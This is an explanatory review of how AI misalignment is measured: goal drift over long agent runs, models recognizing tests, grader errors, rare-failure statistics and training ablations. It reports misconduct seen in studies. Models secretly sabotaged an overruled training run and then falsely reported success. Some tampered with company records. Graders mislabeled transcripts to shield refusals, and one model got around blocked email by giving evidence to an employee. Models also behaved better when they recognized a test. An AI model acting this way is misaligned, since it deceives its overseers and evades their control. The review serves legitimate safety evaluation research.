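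Checking whether the risk per step is constant is hard, because riskier runs tend to fail early and drop out of the average. Suppose half of all tasks carry a risk of 1 percent per step and the other half carry none. At the first step, the average risk is 0.5 percent. After 100 steps, most of the risky runs have failed, so the runs that are still clean are mainly the safe ones, and their average risk is only about 0.27 percent. The agent would seem to have become more careful, although the risk on each task had stayed the same. In real data, this effect could also hide an increase in the risk per task.

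The measured rate of harm per step also depends on what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. Those two actions are a better measure of the agent's opportunities to cause harm than the other 96.

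### Goal drift

If researchers score the same number of steps in every run and vary only what came before, longer runs don't have more chances to fail. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used this design to study goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions made low carbon emissions the real goal but told the agent to pursue profit first, as a temporary step toward it, and to switch to the emissions goal after reaching a financial target. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, then scored ten steps in every run.

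All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after 16 steps. The scored phase was always the same length, so the models didn't drift more because they had more chances to fail. They more often failed to sell their old stocks than bought the wrong new ones.

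Arike and colleagues next tested whether the amount of text caused the drift. They replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and the agents drifted much less in nearly every case. The drift therefore came mostly from the content of the earlier steps. The researchers suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own past actions. When the researchers filled the history with meaningless replies, the agents did worse at their task, which fits this explanation. But most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

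If agents do copy their past actions, a long history could also keep them well behaved, because an agent that has acted properly for 50 steps would have 50 good examples to follow. Arike and colleagues found that when the goal stayed the same throughout, agents with clear instructions resisted pressure to abandon it quite well. They suggest this may be because the agents could keep repeating what they had done at the start.

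*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal almost perfectly over 30 steps of messages urging it to put emissions before profit. Thirty steps isn't very long for a current agent, but the result shows that drift isn't inevitable in a run of that length.

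The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the first 30 steps, during which it drifted from its assigned goal, then had another model continue from that history for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. In a version where the goal changed partway through, the models did worse after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from the longer history. The same model could keep to its goal when continuing from its own history but drift when continuing from another model's, so the history must have caused the difference.

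Some of the apparent drift was confusion about the instructions. GPT-5 mini didn't fully recover until the researchers told it explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already held. The drift in these tests is also mild misconduct, if it is misconduct at all. An agent that favors low emissions when its employer wants profit is disobedient, but it isn't lying or stealing. The experiments show that a model's past actions can make it follow an instruction less closely, but they don't measure how often an honest agent becomes dishonest.

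### When length is a symptom

Many agents work until they decide they are finished, so the length of a run depends partly on how well it goes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If researchers then find more errors in the 80-operation run, the errors may have caused the extra length.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, have results that illustrate the difference between observing length and setting it. They asked whether models fail in consistent or inconsistent ways. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is bias. If its answers are scattered, the error is variance. They call the share due to variance incoherence:

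error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Researchers gave models the same question or programming task at least 30 times and split the runs at the median length. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent, though about as successful on average. But when the researchers increased the length themselves, by giving models a larger reasoning budget on science questions, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning doesn't seem to make most of these models more incoherent. More likely, a model that gets confused tends to both run longer and produce a less predictable result. However, the budget experiment covers only reasoning before an answer, and taking more actions could have a different effect.

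Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced models fail on complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. That would be useful to know about long episodes, but their measure, incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the rate at which the model is misaligned. If a model's error falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the variance within it falls from 0.05 to 0.03, its incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though the error from bias and the error from variance have both fallen.

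### The same task with more text

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, did hold the task fixed. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of filler to the prompt, using either random tokens or text from novels, Wikipedia or descriptions of other tasks. They used the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that a lack of planning ability wouldn't hinder the agents.

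Random filler had opposite effects on different models. GPT-4.1 nano refused about 5 percent of harmful tasks with no filler and about 40 percent with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused nearly everything at every length tested. Evidently, longer prompts do not always make models less safe.

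The refusals are hard to interpret because the models also became less capable. With 200,000 tokens of filler, GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok's fell to zero. A model that can no longer follow its instructions may refuse because it is confused, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. Grok was safer at 200,000 tokens in the sense that it could barely complete anything, but it was also more willing to attempt harmful tasks, which a count of only the harm done would have missed.

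Filler makes the prompt longer without giving the agent more work. A long episode also contains the agent's own decisions, tool results and perhaps some earlier mistakes, and the goal-drift experiments suggest that this content matters more than the number of tokens. Neither Hadeliya and colleagues nor Arike and colleagues varied only the number of steps of real work while keeping the task the same. That may not be perfectly achievable, because extra work usually changes the task, but researchers could get closer by giving an agent a series of unrelated jobs and placing the same test at the fifth, fiftieth or five-hundredth position. They could then clear the agent's history before the test in half of the runs to see whether the history made the difference.

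In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside the evaluation. These incidents show that current models can fail seriously under new conditions. But the agents' tools, tasks, instructions and supervision all differed at once from those of an ordinary assistant, and there was no controlled comparison to show which of these differences mattered.

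## Why safety measurements can credit the wrong feature

Researchers nearly always measure misconduct in staged tests, so they can change one feature, keep everything else fixed and still wrongly credit that feature with making a model safer. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. If extra safety training makes a model better at recognizing tests, and the model behaves better when it recognizes one, its measured misalignment rate will fall even if its conduct outside tests stays the same.

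Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its test runs. It misbehaves at rate r₁ in those runs and r₀ in the others:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose a model never misbehaves in runs it recognizes as tests (r₁ = 0) and misbehaves in 20 percent of the others (r₀ = 20 percent). If it recognizes 10 percent of the test runs before the extra training and 80 percent afterward, the measured rate of misconduct falls from 18 to 4 percent. The training seems to have removed most of the misconduct, but someone whose requests don't look like a test would still see it in 20 percent of runs.

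### Models that recognize a test

Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near copies of its blackmail test. The LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that during behavioral audits, the model said 10 to 15 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that, as he understands it, this came mostly from alignment fine-tuning. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

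So the perfect score overstated the improvement, though perhaps not by much. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96 percent of runs, far more than 7 percent. The 7 percent figure could be too high or too low, because the suppression may have left some awareness in place, and interfering with a model's internal activity can change its behavior for unrelated reasons.

In open models, stated awareness of being tested seems to have a small effect on refusals. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test in about 3 to 6 percent of responses, and they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. Even if awareness caused the whole gap, it raised the overall refusal rate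 by at most about one point (6 percent of 18). The true effect may be smaller, since models are also most inclined to refuse the requests that look most like tests.

Models' awareness of being tested also changes between training stages, so a comparison of stages can mistake a change in awareness for better conduct. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave 444 safety prompts to copies of Olmo 3 from different points in its training. At the end of pretraining, about 1 percent of its reasoning mentioned a possible test. SFT raised the rate, DPO lowered it, and RL then raised it by about half on average. The SFT data is a likely source of this awareness. On the safety prompts that SFT and DPO shared, 21 percent of the SFT responses mentioned a possible test, compared with 8 percent of the preferred DPO responses.

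A model can also detect that it is being tested without saying so in its output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models. The classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance in every model, but at least 94 percent of the models' outputs did not state any awareness of being tested. The classifier's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

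Some of models' apparent awareness of being tested may be familiarity with how benchmarks look. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Instruction tuning improved performance more than size did. But when the researchers mixed the formats, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual, two of the better detectors performed at about chance. A model that behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark will still get a misleading safety score, whether or not it understands what a benchmark is.

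A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort a result only if the model acts on it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only the ability to recognize tests and leaves out the tendency to act on that recognition as too hard to measure yet. The evidence on that tendency is mixed. When Nayan and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests saying that a grader would assess the response, average compliance across 35 models fell from 18.0 to 13.2 percent. But a sentence saying that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2 percent. Perhaps both sentences lower compliance by making the request seem serious. The model's belief about the test's purpose also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of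 its boundaries.

### Counting rare failures

When a model does well on a test, the number of runs limits what anyone can conclude. In AM-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no misaligned runs among the 875 with neither a threat nor an opportunity. If its true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

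(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 875 runs, the bound is about 0.34 percent. A model with that rate would misbehave 3,400 times in a million such tasks.

The real bound is looser, because the 875 runs were 25 repeats of 35 scenarios. If some scenarios always make the model misbehave and the rest never do, repeating a scenario adds no information. The effective sample size is then 35, and the scenarios that cause misbehavior could make up to about 8 percent of the population the researchers drew from.

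Comparing two low rates takes far more runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about this many runs of each version of the model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a 10 percent failure rate from a 20 percent rate takes about 200 runs per version, but telling 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent takes about 23,500. At those lower rates, researchers who ran each version only 875 times would expect about one failure from the first and two from the second. An ablation could therefore double the risk of a rare failure and still look harmless. Researchers often avoid this problem by using scenarios in which models misbehave frequently, but those scenarios tend to be contrived, and a feature that matters in them may matter less elsewhere.

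### One trained model is a sample of one

Running a model more times measures that model more precisely. It doesn't show what would happen if the developers repeated the training, which involves random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If researchers train k models in the same way and run each one n times, the variance of their average misalignment rate is roughly

τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(k × n)

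Here τ² is the variance between training runs and p is the average rate. More test runs shrink only the second term. In an invented example, the misalignment rate averages 20 percent and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If we train one model per version and test each 10,000 times, the sampling error in each rate is only 0.4 points. But the difference between the versions has a standard deviation of about 4 points from random variation in training, so an apparent effect of 4 points could easily be chance.

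Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of luck in small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same post-training examples in different orders. They tested the resulting 150 models on about 3,200 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49 percent of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the particular pretraining run for 32 percent, and the order of the post-training examples for 19 percent. Luck therefore mattered about as much as the data, but these estimates are rough. The interval for the data's share runs from 12 to 70 percent.

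Luck had an even larger influence on which jailbreaks worked. Two models that shared a base model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81, and changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.78. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run on their own hardware with its original random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. The new models were barely more similar to the original than a model with a different seed was.

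Most experiments on post-training start both versions from the same base model, which can avoid much of this noise, but the result may then be specific to that base model. Some noise also remains. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Experiments on pretraining text have no shared base model to start from, and they are the most expensive to repeat. Tice and colleagues, for example, trained each of their models once.

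### New failures after better scores

After Anthropic's models scored perfectly on the blackmail test, Lynch and colleagues looked for other ways models from several companies might misbehave as agents. They wrote new scenarios, ran them with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, and found four kinds of failure in the transcripts.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a research project to remove a model's capacity for introspection. Gemini has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. Gemini replaced the file the training run needed with one full of zeros, so the run changed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted this only when the lead asked detailed questions. In another scenario, a founder who is closing his company asks for help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading figure and deleted the payment from a company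 record, but refused to falsify the board minutes.

The third failure occurs when models grade other models. The researchers showed a grader transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked it to label whether the model had followed instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant." They also told the grader that transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would serve as negative examples in training, to discourage such behavior in future models. Many Claude graders acknowledged the refusal in their reasoning but still answered "compliant."

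In the fourth, Claude Opus 4.5 believed its company was publishing a misleading safety claim. Company leaders told it to drop the matter, and software blocked its email to outside auditors. Claude then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence and drafted a message for her to post where other companies would see it.

The table shows the rates for six of the models on the three failures that a grader could count most directly. The first two columns come from 20 runs per model and the third from 90.

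| Model | Secretly sabotages the project | Tampers with company records | Gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5% | 85% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 82% |

Each column would give a different ranking of the models. Sonnet 4.6, which did best in AM-Bench by a wide margin, has the worst score in the last column. This is partly because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios against particular models until they found failures, and chose transcripts about values that Claude tends to defend. For this reason, they warn against treating the rates as a ranking. Twenty runs is also very few, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 14 percent.

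The results don't establish that Anthropic's safety training only taught its models to pass the blackmail test. None of the Claude models sabotaged the project in secret, and most of them tampered with records in 15 percent of runs or fewer, although Opus 4.6 did so in 40 percent. The low rates may mean that the training carried over to new situations. Or earlier Claude models might have done equally well, in which case the training didn't cause the low rates. Lynch and colleagues didn't run the new scenarios on models with and without the safety training, so nobody can tell which explanation is right. The wrong labels differ from blackmail because the graders were often protecting conduct that they judged to be right. Training on ethical reasoning might leave that tendency unchanged or even strengthen it, and a test about self-preservation wouldn't show which had happened.

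The same model can get different safety results depending on the format of the test. UK AISI looked for sabotage of safety research in several Claude models and found none when the models started the work themselves. It then placed the models partway through a run in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, Opus 4.6 3 percent and Opus 4.7 never. The second test is more relevant to an agent that takes over another agent's work than to a model that always starts from scratch, which may never face that situation. Test format also mattered in OpenAI's midtraining experiment, where documents about well-behaved AIs helped on two-option questions but made no significant difference in agentic tests.

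### Errors in grading

Automated graders score most of these tests, and their mistakes can hide an effect or create one. If a grader catches a share s of the real misconduct and wrongly flags a share f of the good runs, then

measured rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

When the grader's detection rate s and false-alarm rate f are the same for both versions of a model, its errors only make the difference between them look smaller. A grader whose accuracy depends on the version is a greater danger. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 10 percent of runs, but one has been trained to explain itself in ethical language, and the grader catches only 60 percent of its misconduct, compared with 90 percent of the other's. Even with no false alarms, the measured rates are 6 percent for the trained version and 9 percent for the other, so the training seems to have cut misconduct by a third.

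Researchers usually check a grader against people's labels, but high agreement can be weak evidence that the grader is accurate. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports 93 percent agreement for the grader it used to classify models' reasoning. If misconduct occurs in 1 percent of runs, a grader that never flags anything would agree with people 99 percent of the time. People also disagree with one another. In Chang and colleagues' study, two of the authors labeled 1,200 responses, and their agreement scored 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their final labels still supported the paper's main finding, but the gap was about a quarter smaller than with the automated grader.

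A grader's instructions can affect results as much as the choice of grader. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the same outputs for stated awareness on two scales. About 3 to 6 percent of outputs from the post-trained Olmo models scored above zero on a 0-to-3 scale, where GPT-5.4 was told to choose the lower category when in doubt. On a 0-to-100 scale, 57 to 67 percent scored above zero. Measured awareness rose after SFT on both scales, by a few percentage points on the first and more than 40 on the second. Nayan and colleagues tested 140 combinations of model and wording and found a significant change in compliance in 21 of them when a language model was the grader, but in only one when the grader looked for keywords.

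The labeling experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows that the purpose of a label can also bias a grader. When they reversed the stated consequence, so that "compliant" transcripts would become the negative examples, Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels on the same transcripts fell from 74 to 3 percent. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate from 86 to 7 percent, though the model then often declined to give a label. This matters for causal claims because a company may use one of its own models to judge whether safety training worked. If the grader shares the values that the training teaches, it may be more lenient with models that received more of that training.

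Some scores don't measure the model alone. Anzen Research, which audited the open model Kimi K3, warns that some of its refusal figures reflect filters run by the company hosting the model. Lynch and colleagues report no rate for coaching a person to leak information because they had no reliable automated grader for it.

### Making the tests harder to fit

The simplest precaution is to keep some tests away from the people who design the training. Kutasov and colleagues' broader audit served as such a test, and it showed that training on near copies of the blackmail scenario hadn't helped much elsewhere. But a held-out test becomes less useful as developers use it to choose between models. If they try ten versions of the training and release the model that scores best on the test, they have fitted the model to that test without training on it.

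Another approach is to make tests resemble ordinary use. UK AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that simulates realistic deployments. Igor Ivanov, who designs such tests, writes in a forum comment that models can't distinguish some of his from production data. He adds that Petri's own measures reduce how often models mention a test, but that another method of checking the transcripts still reveals a problem. Small details can matter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated awareness of the test, even in capable models. Researchers can also use real user prompts, which don't need to be simulated, but serious misconduct is so rare in them that they need the sample sizes described above.

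Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can use a more direct method: suppress awareness of being tested in versions with and without a safety feature, then see whether the difference between them remains. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because a model may act on awareness that it never writes down. At present, mostly the companies that develop leading commercial models can do this with them.

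Using several graders from different companies guards against a bias like the one in the Claude labels, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly labeled the same transcripts correctly. It helps less when the graders make the same mistakes, such as accepting a confident summary of work the model never did. To catch those mistakes, people have to check a sample of runs from each version of the model, including runs that every grader passed.

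## Why few such experiments are run and why their results seldom carry over

Even with a perfect test, researchers need a second model for comparison, and training one is expensive. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 hours for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter base models. (An H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and an H100 hour is one chip running for one hour.) Suppose a group wanted to test four features at that scale: writing about AI in pretraining, documents about good conduct in midtraining, safety examples in SFT, and safety rewards in RL. Every combination would take 2⁴ = 16 models:

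16 × 20,000 = 320,000 H100 hours

This estimate leaves out post-training and any repeats. A cluster of 1,000 chips could do the work in about two weeks, which is a small job for a leading AI company but out of reach for most university groups. Tice and colleagues depended on outside backers for computing time. They trained several weak models instead of fewer strong ones so they could compare more kinds of data.

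Sixteen models would at least give a fairly precise answer about each feature, because eight models would have it and eight wouldn't. In the earlier invented example, luck in training shifted a model's misalignment rate by a standard deviation of 3 points, so the difference between two single models had a standard deviation of about 4. With eight models on each side, it falls to

3 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 1.5 points

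An interaction is harder to measure because estimating it requires comparing four groups of four models, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of 3 points. Training every combination three times would cut that to about 1.7 points but take 960,000 hours.

Researchers can use much less compute by sharing the early stages of training across models. Only one of the four features belongs to pretraining, so two pretraining runs could supply all 16 models. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, two pretraining runs and four midtraining runs would take about 44,000 hours. But the pretraining comparison would again depend on one run of each kind, so chance could affect the result.

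Late changes take even less time. By the same arithmetic, the final billion tokens that Tice and colleagues added to some models took only about 36 hours. OpenAI says one reason it studied midtraining is that developers can try changes there with less risk than in pretraining, so they are more likely to adopt them. Experiments therefore tend to concentrate on the late stages, whether or not those stages matter most.

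### What outsiders can work with

Companies rarely release copies of a commercial model from before post-training or between its stages, so outsiders mostly rely on open projects. Olmo 3 is especially useful because the Allen Institute publishes its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Bharadwaj and Kirk used these copies to see when the model began to mention being tested. Tice and colleagues used Olmo 3's SFT data and DPO method for their own models, so they had to design only the part of training they wanted to vary. Google DeepMind used Olmo 3's prompts to find out which answers taught Gemini to blackmail.

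The published data allows a more direct experiment. According to Tice and colleagues, about 150,000 of the 2.15 million SFT conversations and 26,000 of the 270,000 DPO pairs are safety examples. Someone could remove them, repeat the later stages and measure what changed.

Tice and colleagues have also released their models, tests and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents. OpenAI used some of those documents in its midtraining experiment.

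Open models small enough for outsiders to retrain may be too weak to carry out the misconduct that people worry about. The 6.9-billion-parameter models can't complete long tasks with tools, and Olmo almost never identifies the opportunity for blackmail. Removing the safety examples from its training data might therefore have no effect on blackmail, even if similar examples prevent it in a stronger model.

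### How product development hides causes

Companies have stronger models and all the data, but they train the models to make a product. Kutasov and colleagues report that between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic added constitution documents, better example responses and more varied RL environments, and made what they call "more prosaic" improvements to its data, environments and rewards. All these changes together produced the fall in blackmail between the two releases. The company's smaller experiments show that several of the changes can help, but not how much each one contributed to Opus 4.5.

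Anthropic does run ablations. Kutasov and colleagues describe a process in which researchers guess the cause of a problem and test the guess, for instance by running RL with and without a suspect environment. They then look for a remedy that also improves results on a held-out test, apply it to a large training run, and check for the expected improvement. If the large run goes well, the company has little commercial reason to train a second large model without the remedy, though doing so would show what the remedy did at full scale.

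The rest of the training recipe also changes. Kutasov and colleagues say that the RL environments companies use to improve capabilities are growing and changing quickly, so safety data that was once enough may no longer be. By the time someone explains one model's behavior, the company may be training the next model differently.

Removing safeguards from a frontier model can also be dangerous. OpenAI left safety training out of its midtraining experiment, but that model was only about the size of o4-mini. Researchers would have to contain a much stronger model without safety training while giving it tools and opportunities to misbehave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Such an incident gives companies good reason to run these experiments on smaller models, even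 though the results may not apply to their largest ones.

### Three results about RL

The companies' findings on RL seem to conflict. Google DeepMind found little difference between Gemini models trained only with SFT and the finished versions, while Anthropic and OpenAI saw safety scores improve during RL.

| | Google DeepMind | Kutasov and colleagues (Anthropic) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | A Haiku-class model | About the size of o4-mini |
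| Training before RL | Gemini's own SFT mixture | SFT with some safety data; constitution documents in three of four versions | SFT on reasoning tasks, with no safety training |
| What RL rewarded | Whatever Google's production training rewards | Harmless conduct | Correct answers in mathematics, code and reasoning |
| Comparison | Finished model against one with no stages after SFT | The same model at different points in RL | The same model at different points in RL |
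| Result | Nearly the same scores | Better alignment | Better scores on every chat test except blackmail |

One possible explanation is that the models had different amounts left to learn. OpenAI's model had received no safety training, whereas Gemini may already have learned from SFT most of what RL could teach it. Google could check by running its usual RL on a Gemini model whose SFT contained no safety examples. If the explanation is right, RL should raise that model's scores.

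The rewards differed too. Anthropic rewarded harmless conduct and, unsurprisingly, got more of it. But RL improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their scores on open-ended alignment questions, and Kutasov and colleagues don't know why.

OpenAI's result is stranger because nothing in its RL rewarded good behavior. Better reasoning may have helped the model work out what a prompt required, which would raise its score on following OpenAI's written rules. It may also have become better at recognizing tests, as Olmo 3 seems to have done during RL. The improvement also depended on the test. Scores on the two-option questions stayed level or fell slightly in two of the three versions, and rose and then fell in the third, which was trained on misaligned-AI documents.

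RL may also have changed behavior that these tests didn't measure. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as RL went on. A model could develop that habit while its scores on ordinary chat tests improved.

These explanations could all be partly right. To separate them, researchers could take the three companies' starting models, train a separate copy of each with each company's rewards, and run the same tests on the nine trained models. No company could do this alone, because each has only its own models and rewards.

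### From one model to another

Another developer cannot predict from any of the three results what RL will do to its own model, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both give similar warnings about their own findings. Anthropic has used the methods from its blackmail research on every production model since Opus 4.5 but has no systematic evidence on how the methods' effects change with scale.

The little evidence about scale is mixed. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that pretraining has more influence on the final model as models and datasets grow. But Tice and colleagues' documents had less effect on OpenAI's stronger model, in an experiment that also differed from theirs in other ways. A proper test would apply the same training recipe to models of several sizes and measure whether the effect grows or shrinks.

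Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about situations outside the test. With a causal finding, both the test and the training recipe may differ from the ones that matter to another developer. That developer can reuse the hypothesis and the method but has to measure the size of the effect again.

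### What would make these studies more common

The easiest improvement would be for companies to give researchers access to models from the intermediate stages of training. A company that trains a model in stages already has copies from those stages or could save them. Publishing the weights of a frontier base model would give everyone a powerful model without safety training, but a company could keep the weights private and let selected researchers send the model prompts. Researchers could then test the pretrained Gemini models, the comparison missing from Google's experiment.

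Shared tests would also help. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that companies should compare notes on such tests because "no single research team can explore the full space" of possible scenarios. That exercise couldn't identify causes because it compared finished models, which differ in almost every way. If the companies ran the same tests on each model before and after RL, they would at least know whether their results really disagree.

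Companies could also preregister their ablations. Before training, they would write down which ingredient they planned to remove, which tests they would run, how many models they would train and how large a difference would count, and they would publish the result whatever it was. This matters because a company that compares two equally safe models on 50 tests should expect two or three "significant" differences by chance, at the usual 5 percent level. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) makes a related proposal that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. One of those claims could be "This training removed the blackmail."

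In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let some outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. That month, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data,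 legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Two of the projects directly concern the effects of training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample copies of a model from OpenAI's largest RL run and choose its own experiments within an agreed scope. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will have access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes to training, and will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls.

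This is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

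For causal questions, the most important access is the ability to retrain a model with something changed. METR's samples could show whether misconduct rose or fell during OpenAI's RL, but several rewards act on a model at once, and samples alone can't show which was responsible. In October, METR asked for access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its agreement is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The work METR had listed by early November consisted of reviews of risk reports, tests of finished models and attempts to defeat monitoring systems, with no training ablations.

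Publication may be a harder problem than access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risks. The overlap is large for training experiments, because the data mixture and the rewards are trade secrets and also the likely causes of the model's behavior. An evaluator could discover why a model behaves safely but be unable to publish the details another developer would need to judge whether the finding applies to its own model.
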